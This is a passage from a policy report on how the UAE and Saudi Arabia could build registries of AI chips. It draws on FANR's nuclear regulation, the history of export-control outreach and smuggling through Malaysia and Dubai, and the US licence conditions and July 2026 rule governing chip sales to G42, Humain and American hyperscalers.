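The overlap also involved Barakah's builders. In October 2013, Lightbridge joined Lloyd's Register on a two-year contract to recheck how Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power bought equipment and materials for its plants (Lightbridge (2014)). The Korean company's parent, the Korea Electric Power Corporation, was leading construction at Barakah. Eight months later, Lightbridge and Lloyd's Register agreed to help FANR inspect that construction. World Nuclear News' *Lloyd's joins Lightbridge in the UAE* called the FANR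 work a "major milestone" for Lloyd's Register.

The Korean contract was itself for independent checking, and it may have taught the firms where to look for faults at Barakah. Nothing public suggests that either firm softened a finding. The IAEA's reviewers did not object to how much work FANR gave to contractors in 2011, provided that FANR knew enough to judge the results itself.

A chip agency may find it harder to avoid such conflicts, because many of the firms able to audit a large hardware inventory probably already work for the hyperscalers or would like to. The agency could ask bidders what share of their revenue comes from the companies they would inspect, and exclude those with a large share from the physical counts. Those firms could still do less sensitive work, such as building the database.

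### Loyalty to an exporter state

A host state may also worry that foreign staff will pass information to their home governments. In its early years, FANR had an American director general and an American strategic adviser, and it relied on reviews by the regulator of the country selling the reactors. This worry would be greater for a chip registry, because the United States controls the chips and has a strong interest in knowing where they are.

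FANR required consultants working on the security of radioactive materials to do that work on its premises. If a court or law required Lightbridge to reveal confidential information, the company had to tell FANR's director general immediately and try to prevent or limit the disclosure. A chip agency could copy that clause, but it would give the agency only a warning, because an American firm would still have to obey a valid American order.

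US officials might trust a registry more if people they knew were helping to run it. The US and the host government would do better to agree openly on which records US officials may see than to leave the host wondering what its consultants are reporting. It would also help to hire from several countries, as FANR did when it combined American advisers with Korean and European reviewers.

### Recruiting for a chip agency

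The UAE would again have to look abroad for some of the skills. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with over 50 percent in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, nearly 70 percent in the United States and over 90 percent in Israel. The estimate covers where people studied, not their nationality, so an Emirati with a degree from Manchester would count among the other 85 percent. A registry also needs auditors and data-center technicians more than AI researchers. Even so, Saudi Arabia should find it easier than the UAE to recruit locally.

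The 2026 war with Iran has probably made foreign recruitment harder. Just Security expects this effect, citing a warning from a group representing advanced industries in Israel that many employees had sought to relocate. The UAE is more exposed than Israel because so much of its workforce comes from abroad. FANR's latest staff figures are too old to test this forecast, as they date from February, before Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain went offline in early March.

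One modest sign of resilience is that FANR still had eight resident inspectors at Barakah in June, a month after the drone strike there, according to Aletihad's *FANR Director-General visits Barakah Nuclear Power Plant, highlights continuous regulatory oversight* (2026). That was three more than in 2016, though the announcement does not give their nationalities.

A new agency would also face pressure to hire nationals from the start. *Nationwide push for employment inspections* (Maqbool, October 2025) describes a UAE programme to put more Emiratis into inspection and regulatory jobs, with training that includes the use of AI. Its priorities include food safety and infrastructure. Chip inspection would fit the programme well, because learning to check serial numbers takes a graduate much less time than learning to judge a reactor's safety.

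The harder posts require people who can reconcile a large operator's records and recognize a false explanation. An agency could hire foreigners for these posts and pair each with a national from the first census onwards. The foreigner's contract should end when the national has reconciled a whole data hall without help, even if that takes longer than planned. FANR's figures show that an agency can raise its share of national staff for years without replacing any foreigners, so a target for that share would be a weaker test, though easier to announce.

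## Export control outreach to trading hubs

Most states that host large data centers already employ officials to monitor sensitive goods at the border under strategic trade controls, national laws that require permits to export, re-export or tranship goods with military uses. (To tranship cargo is to move it from one ship or plane to another on the way to a third country.) A chip registry could use these permits to record chips leaving the country and, in some countries, chips arriving. The United States and the European Union have spent more than twenty years helping other countries, including Malaysia and the UAE, write and enforce such laws.

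### What the programmes teach

The US State Department runs the Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme and borrows instructors from five other departments and from private firms. EXBS had about $175 million for fiscal years 2003 to 2006, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2007). Smaller programmes at the Energy and Defense departments brought the total to about $234 million, spread over 66 countries.

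The EU's Partner-to-Partner programme began in 2004 with four countries in southeastern Europe and now has more than 30 partners, according to the European Union's *Dual-use trade control* (dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses). Its budgets are modest. According to the European Commission, one project had €2 million to cover the six Gulf monarchies, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon from January 2022 to June 2025. That is about €63,000 per country per year, enough for some workshops and study visits but not an office.

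A country usually starts with a control list, which names the goods that need a permit. Four groups of supplier states publish such lists, covering nuclear, chemical and biological, missile-related, and conventional military goods. The EU combines them into one document, and more than 17 of its partners have adopted some version of it. Copying the EU list saves a small ministry a lot of technical drafting, but the ministry also has to copy the updates.

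Next, the country needs people who can issue permits. *Successful US - UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop* (2007), a cable from the US Embassy in Abu Dhabi, describes two days of teaching that September. Officials from five American departments explained how to structure a licensing system and what an application should contain, and went through two successful investigations. The Emirati lawyers "appeared shocked" at how many licences the United States issues each year, and worried that they had no technical experts to review applications. The Americans suggested borrowing experts from universities or the state oil company. Chip permits would require less of this expertise, because reviewers can usually look up a chip's computing power by its model number.

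Outreach programmes teach customs officers to recognize controlled goods. The US Energy Department taught Turkish inspectors to identify nuclear-related items in 2004 and 2005, and gave similar courses in Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea. The EU programme also places experts inside national authorities and runs exercises for several agencies at once, according to Expertise France, the French agency that manages part of it.

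Licensing software connects the permit office to customs. In *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2012), Dunne, a former British customs official, explains that a well-integrated system checks each export declaration against the permit and deducts the shipment from the quantity allowed. Dunne noted that few countries had moved toward such a system. The EU ran a workshop on online licensing in the UAE in 2011. The same software could remove each exported chip's serial number from the register.

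### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

In October 2003, authorities seized five containers bound for Libya that held parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made the parts and shipped them to a trading company in Dubai, according to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*. The organizer was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan who worked for Abdul Qadeer Khan, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Khan's network first supplied Pakistan, then sold nuclear technology to other states for profit.

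Neither Malaysia nor the UAE had a strategic trade law at the time. Few countries did until April 2004, when UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt controls. Malaysia began drafting its law in 2005, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. EXBS sponsored a legal workshop in Malaysia that August and a licensing workshop for Malaysian officials in Washington in February 2007.

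Malaysia adopted the law on 5 April 2010, six and a half years after the seizure and one week before a nuclear security summit in Washington. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggested in *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* that the prime minister had not wanted to arrive empty-handed. The summit probably explains the date, but officials had already been working on the law's contents for five years, with some American advice.

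According to NTI, a Washington nonproliferation group, traffickers used Malaysian ports noticeably more after Dubai tightened its controls under pressure from the United States and other countries. Chip smugglers could move just as easily, so a strict chip registry in Malaysia might send some of them to Thailand unless Thailand keeps one too.

The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) covers export, transhipment, transit and brokering, but not import. That scope made sense for stopping weapons parts from leaving the country, and it helps explain why Malaysia's later permit rule for AI chips records departures but not arrivals.

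Outsiders doubted that Malaysia would enforce the law. The Project 2049 Institute (2010), an American research group, pointed to the government's losses in by-elections and its contradictory statements on whether it had cut off gasoline supplies to Iran. But Mohamed Shahabar Abdul Kareem, the first official to run the permit system, told Niam, a reporter for the Bernama news agency, that the law had helped Malaysia's aircraft repair industry. The United States controls most aircraft parts, and it was more willing to approve them for Malaysia once it could learn who the end users were. Shahabar was praising his own system, but his explanation is plausible. Data-center companies might likewise accept a registry if it meant faster approval of their next chips.

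### Dubai and the 2007 law

Dubai had been a route for nuclear goods long before Khan's shipment to Libya. In 1982 a German dealer sent 70 tons of Chinese heavy water through Dubai to India and Argentina, according to the Wisconsin Project. Dubai had the region's biggest port, free zones where foreigners could easily set up companies, and close trading links with Iran.

In December 2004 the UAE told the UN that it would finish an export control law "in the very near future". More than two years of American pressure followed. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a new category, "Destinations of Diversion Concern", for countries that would face extra licence requirements, and made clear that the UAE was the target. Shulman (2007), the lawyer for the Wisconsin Project, urged the department to list the UAE among the first countries, since this might prompt the UAE to act. The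 UAE's president issued the law on 31 August, according to WAM's *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007).

The threat seems to have determined the timing of the law, and outside help shaped its content. Issa Baddour, one of the drafters, told visiting American officials that workshops sponsored by their government had helped, and that the part on strategic goods followed Singapore's law. He had reason to be polite to his guests, but Singapore's influence is plausible because the UAE even adopted its control list, which Singapore was about to replace with one that had over 1,000 more items.

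A decree in September 2008 made 14 amendments to the law, none of them major, and Dunne takes this early revision as a sign that the UAE may have rushed the law. The law was also of limited use without rules and staff. In June 2009, almost two years after it passed, Emirati officials told an American delegation that they had not yet drafted implementing regulations or set up a licensing authority, according to a leaked cable from the US Embassy in Abu Dhabi (2009). The head of the planned executive office expected to start with about 20 people. In March 2012 the regulations were still in draft and the law still had no control list attached.

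A court dismissed an early prosecution involving zirconium, a metal used in reactor fuel, after the judge observed that the controls covered zirconium rods but the goods were a pipe. Expert witnesses had also confused the court. Prosecutors appealed, and the US Justice Department helped train judicial officials that July. A prosecution under a chip law could fail in the same way if the law listed processors but not the servers that contain them.

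The UAE had other ways to act. Dunne found that it had used its money-laundering laws to close 41 bank accounts of people and firms under UN sanctions. Newspapers had misreported this in 2010 as the closure of more than 40 companies over dual-use trade and money laundering. Officials could also cancel visas and withdraw operating licences. A host state without a chip law could use some of these powers against a company that refuses to say where its chips went.

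The UAE did not enforce every American export rule. In 2006 it refused to open a container of American aluminium bound for Iran, because the goods were only passing through and were on no international control list. As of 2012 it normally returned goods that came directly from the United States in breach of US rules, but let them continue if they had come through a third country. Many AI servers reach their buyers through a third country, so an agreement on chips should cover those shipments explicitly.

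Dunne attributes most of the progress after 2008 to the UAE's plan for nuclear power, because the government had to reassure reactor suppliers that sensitive goods would not reach its neighbors. EU training picked up again only after the executive office was in place. After a study visit in 2008, the EU held no events with the UAE for about two years, then held four significant ones in 2011.

At the 2007 workshop, the leader of the Emirati legal team also asked the United States for advance notice of licensed goods coming to the UAE, passing through it or due for re-export from it. The embassy recommended the idea to Washington, and the same official raised it again in 2009. In late 2011, no EU government was sharing such information regularly. For chips, advance notice would give the host state a record of arrivals that does not depend on the importer's honesty, and it would require very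 little of the exporter state.

The UAE eventually extended its controls to imports. Importing or exporting a controlled good without a licence carried at least a year in prison, a fine of AED 50,000 (about $14,000), or both, according to Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020). The fine was less than half the 2025 price of one H100-equivalent. ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls* reports that a 2021 decree now sets the penalties. If the UAE's control list includes advanced AI chips, it already has a legal basis for recording their arrival. Dunne pointed out that under such a system, an importer could sell the goods to another local firm, which could then export them. To close this gap, the UAE would need to track domestic transfers as well, as a full registry does.

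### What auditors and scores have measured

Between 2003 and 2006, American programmes spent about $9 million, or about $320,000 per country per year, on seven countries where Khan's network had reportedly operated, including Malaysia and the UAE. GAO could not tell what the money had achieved. The State Department had assessments for 34 of the 56 countries in EXBS, and none included the baseline data needed to measure progress. The contractor who assessed the UAE in 2004 delivered only conclusions, because the contract did not require the data. The Energy Department did better. It had a plan for every country and updated each plan annually.

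*Export Control Assistance* reports that the White House budget office had given EXBS its highest rating, "Effective". GAO's assessment is more useful because it explains what was missing, although its auditors did not visit any of the seven countries. Officials told the auditors that Malaysia, the UAE and Pakistan had all drafted laws while receiving help, but conceded that they could not systematically show that the help had led to the drafts.

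Later scores come from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries and territories on their laws, treaty commitments, monitoring, enforcement and defenses against illicit finance.

| Country | Rank | Score (maximum 1,300) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 |
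| UAE | 36 | 898 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 881 |
| Saudi Arabia | 51 | 791 |
| Thailand | 55 | 776 |
| Bahrain | 74 | 670 |
| Qatar | 87 | 614 |
| Kuwait | 110 | 513 |
| Oman | 143 | 408 |

The world average was 579, up 33 points since the 2021/2022 edition. The UAE had gained 51 points over the same period, so much of its gain may reflect a general trend. Countries together earned 63 percent of the available points for legislation but only 42 percent for enforcement.

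A state can score high on the index and still let many restricted goods through. In June 2022 the US Commerce Department named 17 common transhipment points for restricted goods going to Russia or Belarus, including Singapore and the UAE, which both scored far above the world average. Malaysia was not on the list but reportedly exported some dual-use goods to Russia. *A Strategic Challenge* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) concludes that even strong systems struggled with the unexpected types and numbers of goods that Russia wanted. Smugglers also prefer busy ports, and the index does not adjust for that. AI chips are more like the goods Russia wanted than like centrifuge parts, because thousands of honest firms buy them too.

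Diversion to Iran also continued after the UAE's law. According to the FBI, one group obtained more than 105,000 parts between October 2007 and June 2011 and sent them to Iran through a Dubai company. Computers were a regular part of this trade. The Wisconsin Project lists a UAE firm that forwarded American servers to Iran between 2001 and 2003, and an Iranian company that moved American computer equipment through its Dubai subsidiaries from 2008 to 2012.

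Most of these cases come from American investigations, so they cannot show whether the total rose or fell. The Wisconsin Project says the UAE has stopped more suspicious cargo since 2007. Emirati officials told the Americans in 2009 that one port screened 1,000 items a day and picked five to ten for a closer look. They also said they had told Washington about the cargo they stopped, but the embassy had no record of being told. A shared list of seizures would have helped both sides. The United States has since grown to trust the UAE more, and upgraded its status in July 2026.

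### Why enforcement came later

Malaysia and the UAE both spent years drafting an export control law, then passed it when a foreign deadline approached. A government can meet a deadline with a parliamentary vote or a presidential signature, but hiring permit officers and training judges takes longer, and by then visiting foreign officials have turned to other issues. Staffing is also a yearly cost. Britain spent about €10 million on its export licensing staff in 2010.

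Lack of capacity may only partly explain loose export controls. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* argues that the UAE also had economic reasons to leave its controls loose and may have lacked the political will to confront Iran.

Singapore shows that a trading hub can do better than the UAE, although goods still reached Russia through it. In 2007 it already had a law for the UAE to copy, and it was updating its control list before the UAE had an office to run one. The US Energy Department credits its own work with Singapore for an earlier update to that list. But Singapore's civil service was already stronger, so its success is weak evidence of what training can do for a weaker one.

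Pakistan's experience shows why export controls should not be judged by how early a country adopts them. It passed its export control law in 2004, three years before the UAE and six before Malaysia, and widened its control list in 2006 after talks with EXBS. Yet it ranked 98th in the 2023/2024 index, far below both countries.

The UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, issued its first licence five months after the nuclear law passed, while the country's export control law still lacked regulations after four and a half years. The government had foreign advice on both, but the reactor project could not go ahead without FANR's licences, whereas exporters could keep trading without permits. A chip registry would probably develop faster if data centers needed a registration number to receive their next shipment.

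### The programmes since 2025

EXBS survived the American aid cuts of 2025. In June 2026 the State Department offered $2.44 million for legal and regulatory work in Malaysia, the Philippines, Cambodia and Taiwan, according to *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026). For the first three, the department cited the risk that weak controls could let "advanced technologies", among other goods, reach hostile buyers. We can't tell from one grant how much of the programme is left. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a budget record from the 2020s, lists $55 million for EXBS. Funding averaged about $44 million a year in 2003–2006, but prices have risen by more than half since then, so $55 million buys less now than $44 million did then.

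The EU programme is also still running. In its current phase, Thailand has identified the companies that trade in dual-use goods, and all members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are working on strategic trade controls, according to the European Union's *Project 103 EU P2P Export Control Programme Dual-Use Goods Global*. Thailand's list of companies would be a good start for a chip census. The €6 million project began on 29 December 2023 and was due to last 36 months, according to Expertise France's *European Union "Partner-to-Partner" Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods*. It ends this month unless the EU extends it.

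There is no public sign that either programme teaches customs officers to recognize AI servers. The American grant comes closest, but it pays for legal work. A short course could cover what officers need to know: which processors are controlled, which server models contain them, where to find the serial numbers, and whom to call when a heavy crate of "computer parts" has an implausibly low declared value. Prosecutors and judges should take it too, or the first chip case could end as the zirconium pipe case did.

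## US conditions on AI chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE passed its export control law while the United States was threatening it with extra licence requirements. AI chips give the United States similar influence over Gulf buyers, who can't get comparable hardware elsewhere in large numbers. Since 2023 it has pressed these buyers to cut ties with China, secure their buildings, screen their customers and report on their chips. Companies owe most of these duties directly to the US government, and none of the published terms requires the UAE or Saudi Arabia to keep a record of the chips.

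### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42's close ties to Chinese technology firms put it at a disadvantage from the start. According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), it reached an understanding in 2023 with BIS, the US export-control agency, that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. The Next Web reports that G42 also removed its Huawei equipment to win Microsoft's investment.

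Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, backed by a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) said the two companies developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

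The safeguards were still secret a month later, and some members of Congress doubted that they were adequate (Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024)). That July, the House Select Committee on the CCP accepted that the deal could be very good for the United States, but warned that it might give China indirect access to US technology (*Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024)).

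A contract like this can require G42 to keep an accurate inventory, and Microsoft has a strong reason to insist on this, since missing chips could put its own export licences at risk. But an Emirati regulator that is not a party to the contract would normally have no right to enforce it or to see the inventory.

In December 2024 the US government let Microsoft send advanced AI chips to one of its facilities in the UAE, with what GZERO Media (2024) called "extensive prohibitions". Microsoft received another licence in 2025, after work on cybersecurity and physical security, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). Microsoft had permission to import advanced chips almost a year before G42 did.

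### Validated end users

The Data Center Validated End User scheme, which BIS introduced in autumn 2024, is the part of US export law closest to a chip account. BIS vets a data-center operator once, and suppliers can then ship chips to it without applying for a licence each time. In return, the operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. A chip removed the day after a report could go unreported for six months, twice as long as the draft treaty's 90-day updates would allow.

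The logs would probably contain much of the information a host state needs for its own registry. But the reports go to BIS, and the host state would see them only if BIS or the operator chose to share them.

The Biden administration built on this approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an authorization that let certain companies build data centers in specified places without further permission. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. Its text was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

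The Commerce Department did not mention the validated end-user scheme when it approved chips for G42 and Humain, so the two companies might not file the twice-yearly reports that the scheme requires.

### The framework of May 2025

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The published summary, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It promises a 1-gigawatt data center that meets "robust US security standards", easier Emirati investment in the United States, and a working group within 30 days. It does not specify a number of chips or require anyone to count or report them.

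A second announcement that week, the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), was a little more specific. It limits use of the Abu Dhabi campus's computing power to US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to improve "know-your-customer" checks, in which a cloud company identifies who is renting its chips.

The White House said that the UAE had also committed to bringing its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion (KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). Of the promises made that month, this one had the best chance of a lasting effect in the UAE, because regulations stay in force after chips are delivered. Neither government said which regulations would change.

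The working group met on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and more technical exchanges on export controls. Those exchanges would be a natural place to discuss a national registry, but the progress the department singled out was that of a company, G42, in building a secure computing environment.

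### Up to 35,000 chips each

The US administration had reportedly left G42 out of a deal to supply chips to a few companies in the UAE. In October 2025, G42 argued publicly that it could be trusted with the chips, telling Semafor that its "gold-standard" measures would prevent their diversion to China (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025).

On 19 November, the US approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42 and Humain, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about these requirements, so some details may have been undecided when the department announced the approvals.

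The department still has not published the requirements. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged it to publish them so that chipmakers and data-center operators would know what to build for. The same month, BIS did publish its conditions for selling certain AI chips to China. They limit shipments to half the volume that the supplier sells to US customers, and require buyers to screen their own customers and block unauthorized remote access (Federal Register (2026)).

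Lawyers' accounts give some idea of the Gulf terms. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), UAE companies have built compliance systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. Just Security adds that export licences restricted Chinese customers' remote access to data centers in the UAE. The least is known about reporting duties, including whether the companies must list serial numbers, how often they report, and whether they must tell BIS when a chip moves to another building.

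It is unclear how many GPUs the approval covers. Strictly speaking, a GB300 is a module with two GPUs and a general-purpose processor, so 35,000 of them could mean 35,000 GPUs or 70,000. The count is harder still if the buyer chooses a different model, because the approval is for "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s. Estimates of the electricity needed don't resolve this. The Middle East Institute's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt implies 70 megawatts for 35,000 chips, while Just Security's estimate is 100 megawatts. Whoever kept the running total needed to enforce the cap first had to decide what counted as one chip. A registry with a separate entry for each GPU avoids this problem.

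### What G42 and Humain record

G42 said in November 2025 that its licensed chips would operate in its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of data center controls developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments (G42 (2025)). The controls cover building access and logins, staff screening, activity monitoring, and the separation of regulated equipment from the rest. According to G42, they follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures. One of those measures is keeping an inventory of system components, so G42 probably has much of the data a registry would need.

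G42 has since announced a more ambitious system, the Common Operating Picture. It is meant to verify where American chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also intends to use cryptography to track work on its clusters down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

If both parts worked, they would do more than a simple registry can. The location checks could reveal that a chip had left its data center, and the token records could help detect a forbidden customer using a chip that never moved. The system seems to be at an early stage. G42 described its plans, the State Department said in the spring that G42 and its US partners were "exploring" it, and the UAE Embassy describes a pilot. All three have an interest in the project's success, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than their descriptions.

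The Common Operating Picture is also optional. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised it as "a voluntary framework" in remarks that the UAE Embassy quotes. G42 can presumably change or abandon it, although doing so would damage the company's standing in Washington.

According to the embassy, the system will give US partners a real-time view of the chips. Emirati officials may well see some of the same data, because their government helped design the secure environment. But none of the published descriptions mentions a UAE agency with the right to demand the data or the responsibility for checking it against the chips in the racks.

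Humain must meet the same American requirements, whatever they are. It received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security. In October 2026 it announced a plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with the first phase due this quarter and large deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Fifty of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not name (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

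A Saudi registry would need to record whether that customer will own the chips or only rent them. If the customer owns them, a report from Humain covering only its own chips could leave out more than half the site.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods need a licence. In practice, it requires licences for the most powerful AI chips only when they go to certain groups of countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The UAE was in one of those groups, D:4, because of concerns about missile technology, until a rule effective 10 July moved it to A:5, alongside close American allies.

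That move alone would have let every ordinary buyer in the UAE import AI chips without a licence, so the rule keeps the licence requirement for the UAE and exempts a list of approved recipients. The terms below come from the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees do not qualify |
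| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Any other company | Yes | It can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days |

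The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If G42 ordered chips for an unlisted firm in Dubai to use, the seller would still need a licence. Anyone supplying the UAE branch of a Chinese company would also need one, because the general restrictions on end users still apply.

G42 and Core42 can keep their place on the list if they "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, 270 days after the rule took effect. Otherwise they must apply to stay on it, and BIS will consider their compliance record. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define "become U.S. companies". G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarized in September.

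The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and does not require listed companies to report what they hold. The table for G42 and Core42 has an address column, but both entries are marked "reserved". The table for the eight American companies has no address column. A note allows listed recipients to take delivery at any of their addresses in the UAE, though it refers to a licence exception that G42 and Core42 are not eligible for.

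BIS expected the change to spare applicants about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork worth $950. That estimate covers all the goods affected, not only chips. The saving is tiny compared with the price of the hardware, and each application would have given BIS a chance to ask what had happened to the previous shipment.

### Whether oversight went with the licences

Just Security makes the critics' case that state-backed Emirati companies can now buy advanced chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments, and that the limits on Chinese remote access lapsed with the licences that contained them. The US government has less visibility and less legal authority than before, and the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

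The Commerce Department relies on the UAE's own controls. In the rule, it calls the country a regional leader in strategic trade control and notes that BIS keeps an export control officer there, who works with the local authorities. It lists the goods under control as military, chemical, biological, missile and nuclear, plus "other sensitive items", so AI chips are included only by implication. The UAE's trade controls are better than in 2009, when it had a law but no licensing office. However, the department offers no evidence that the UAE accounts for chips after they arrive, which is a different task from stopping suspicious cargo.

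With a registry, the officer could check a random sample of 300 serial numbers. This might take one person a few days and would probably reveal a loss of one percent of the chips. But the July rule does not require anyone to provide the complete list of serial numbers needed to draw the sample.

Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He said Core42 would not relax its security and compliance measures, which were built with help from the US government and Microsoft. A Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026), gives a fuller account of his reply.

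Al Kaissi was describing Core42's practices, while the critics were mostly concerned with what Washington can enforce. Both could be right, because Core42 may run the same controls as it did in June, but a lapse that once broke a licence condition might now break only the company's own policy.

Just Security's phrase "near-unfettered access" describes G42's access better than the UAE's, since most Emirati companies still need licences. The April deadline also gives G42 a strong reason to behave well this winter. Since the critics wrote in July, the Commerce Department has finalized an AI export rule, as Combs (2026) reported in November in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*.

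The timing suggests that chip accounting was not the main concern. The rule cites the UAE's support against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also stressed the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. Washington seems to have used its leverage to strengthen the alliance.

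### Where Saudi Arabia stands

Saudi Arabia almost certainly still needs a licence for advanced AI chips. Before July, both countries needed US approval for every purchase, according to Just Security, and the new rule changed only the UAE's status. Hancock, writing in November, also describes the easing as a change for the UAE. So the conditions on Humain's approval presumably still apply.

In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. At 35,000 chips per approval, it would need about 17 approvals, and BIS could ask for a better record each time. This gives BIS more leverage than it now has with G42, which can order any number of chips until April.

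Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington considers other Gulf countries, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek the same treatment. If Saudi Arabia gets an identical rule, Humain's reporting duties could end before the country has any records of its own.

Nvidia might become stricter in the meantime. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that he expected the company to honor its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks. These checks would help a Saudi registry if Nvidia shared the results with the Saudi government.

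### What the conditions built

Under the American conditions, G42 removed Chinese equipment, set up a controlled environment that the State Department describes as operational, and presumably trained people who can trace a server from the loading dock to the rack. A registry needs people with those skills, but they work for G42, so a state agency would have to hire them away or train its own.

A company's system also covers only that company's chips. Helberg described the Common Operating Picture as covering clusters that G42 uses and owns. It would not cover chips that Microsoft or Oracle own, or those that government agencies buy. These gaps could be large. According to the UAE Embassy, the first 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus are due to open in 2026. At the Middle East Institute's rate, that capacity would support about 250,000 chips, seven times G42's original allowance.

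The licence conditions on G42's own chips did not last long either. The July rule came less than eight months after the approval, and the UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery only in May. Unless the chips arrived much earlier, the conditions applied to them for a few months at most.

The UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States had a more lasting effect than the chip conditions. It made the UAE bring the additional protocol into force, so the country would still have to account to the IAEA for its nuclear material if the agreement ended. Once BIS stops asking for G42's chip reports, no other outside body has a treaty right to them.

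Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both G42 and the UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, so a registry under that council would be checking its own chairman's company. American officials might reasonably prefer to get reports directly from the companies, but the United States still needs a registry's records to compare with G42's. The conflict of interest is a good reason to put the registry in an independent agency, as the UAE did with nuclear regulation.

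### Terms that would have left a register behind

The easiest addition to the 2025 approvals would have been a clause requiring G42 and Humain each to send a named agency in its own country a copy of any inventory it sent BIS. The agency could have started with one official and a spreadsheet, and it would have had an initial record of the company's chips when the rules changed.

American hyperscalers would object if the clause extended to them. The UAE government backs G42, which competes with some of them, and a list of Microsoft's chips would be useful to a competitor. The agreement would have to keep each company's figures inside the agency and make leaking them an offence, but the agency could still publish national totals.

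The reporting duty also needed to outlast the licence. A single sentence could have tied the duty to the chip, requiring the owner to keep reporting until someone certified that the chip had been destroyed or lawfully exported, even if new purchases no longer required permission.

Staged delivery would have given the host government a reason to register and inspect the chips. BIS could have released the 35,000 chips in five lots of 7,000. The first lot would have shipped immediately. The second would have followed once the local agency had recorded the first lot's serial numbers and American and local inspectors had jointly checked a random 300 of its chips.

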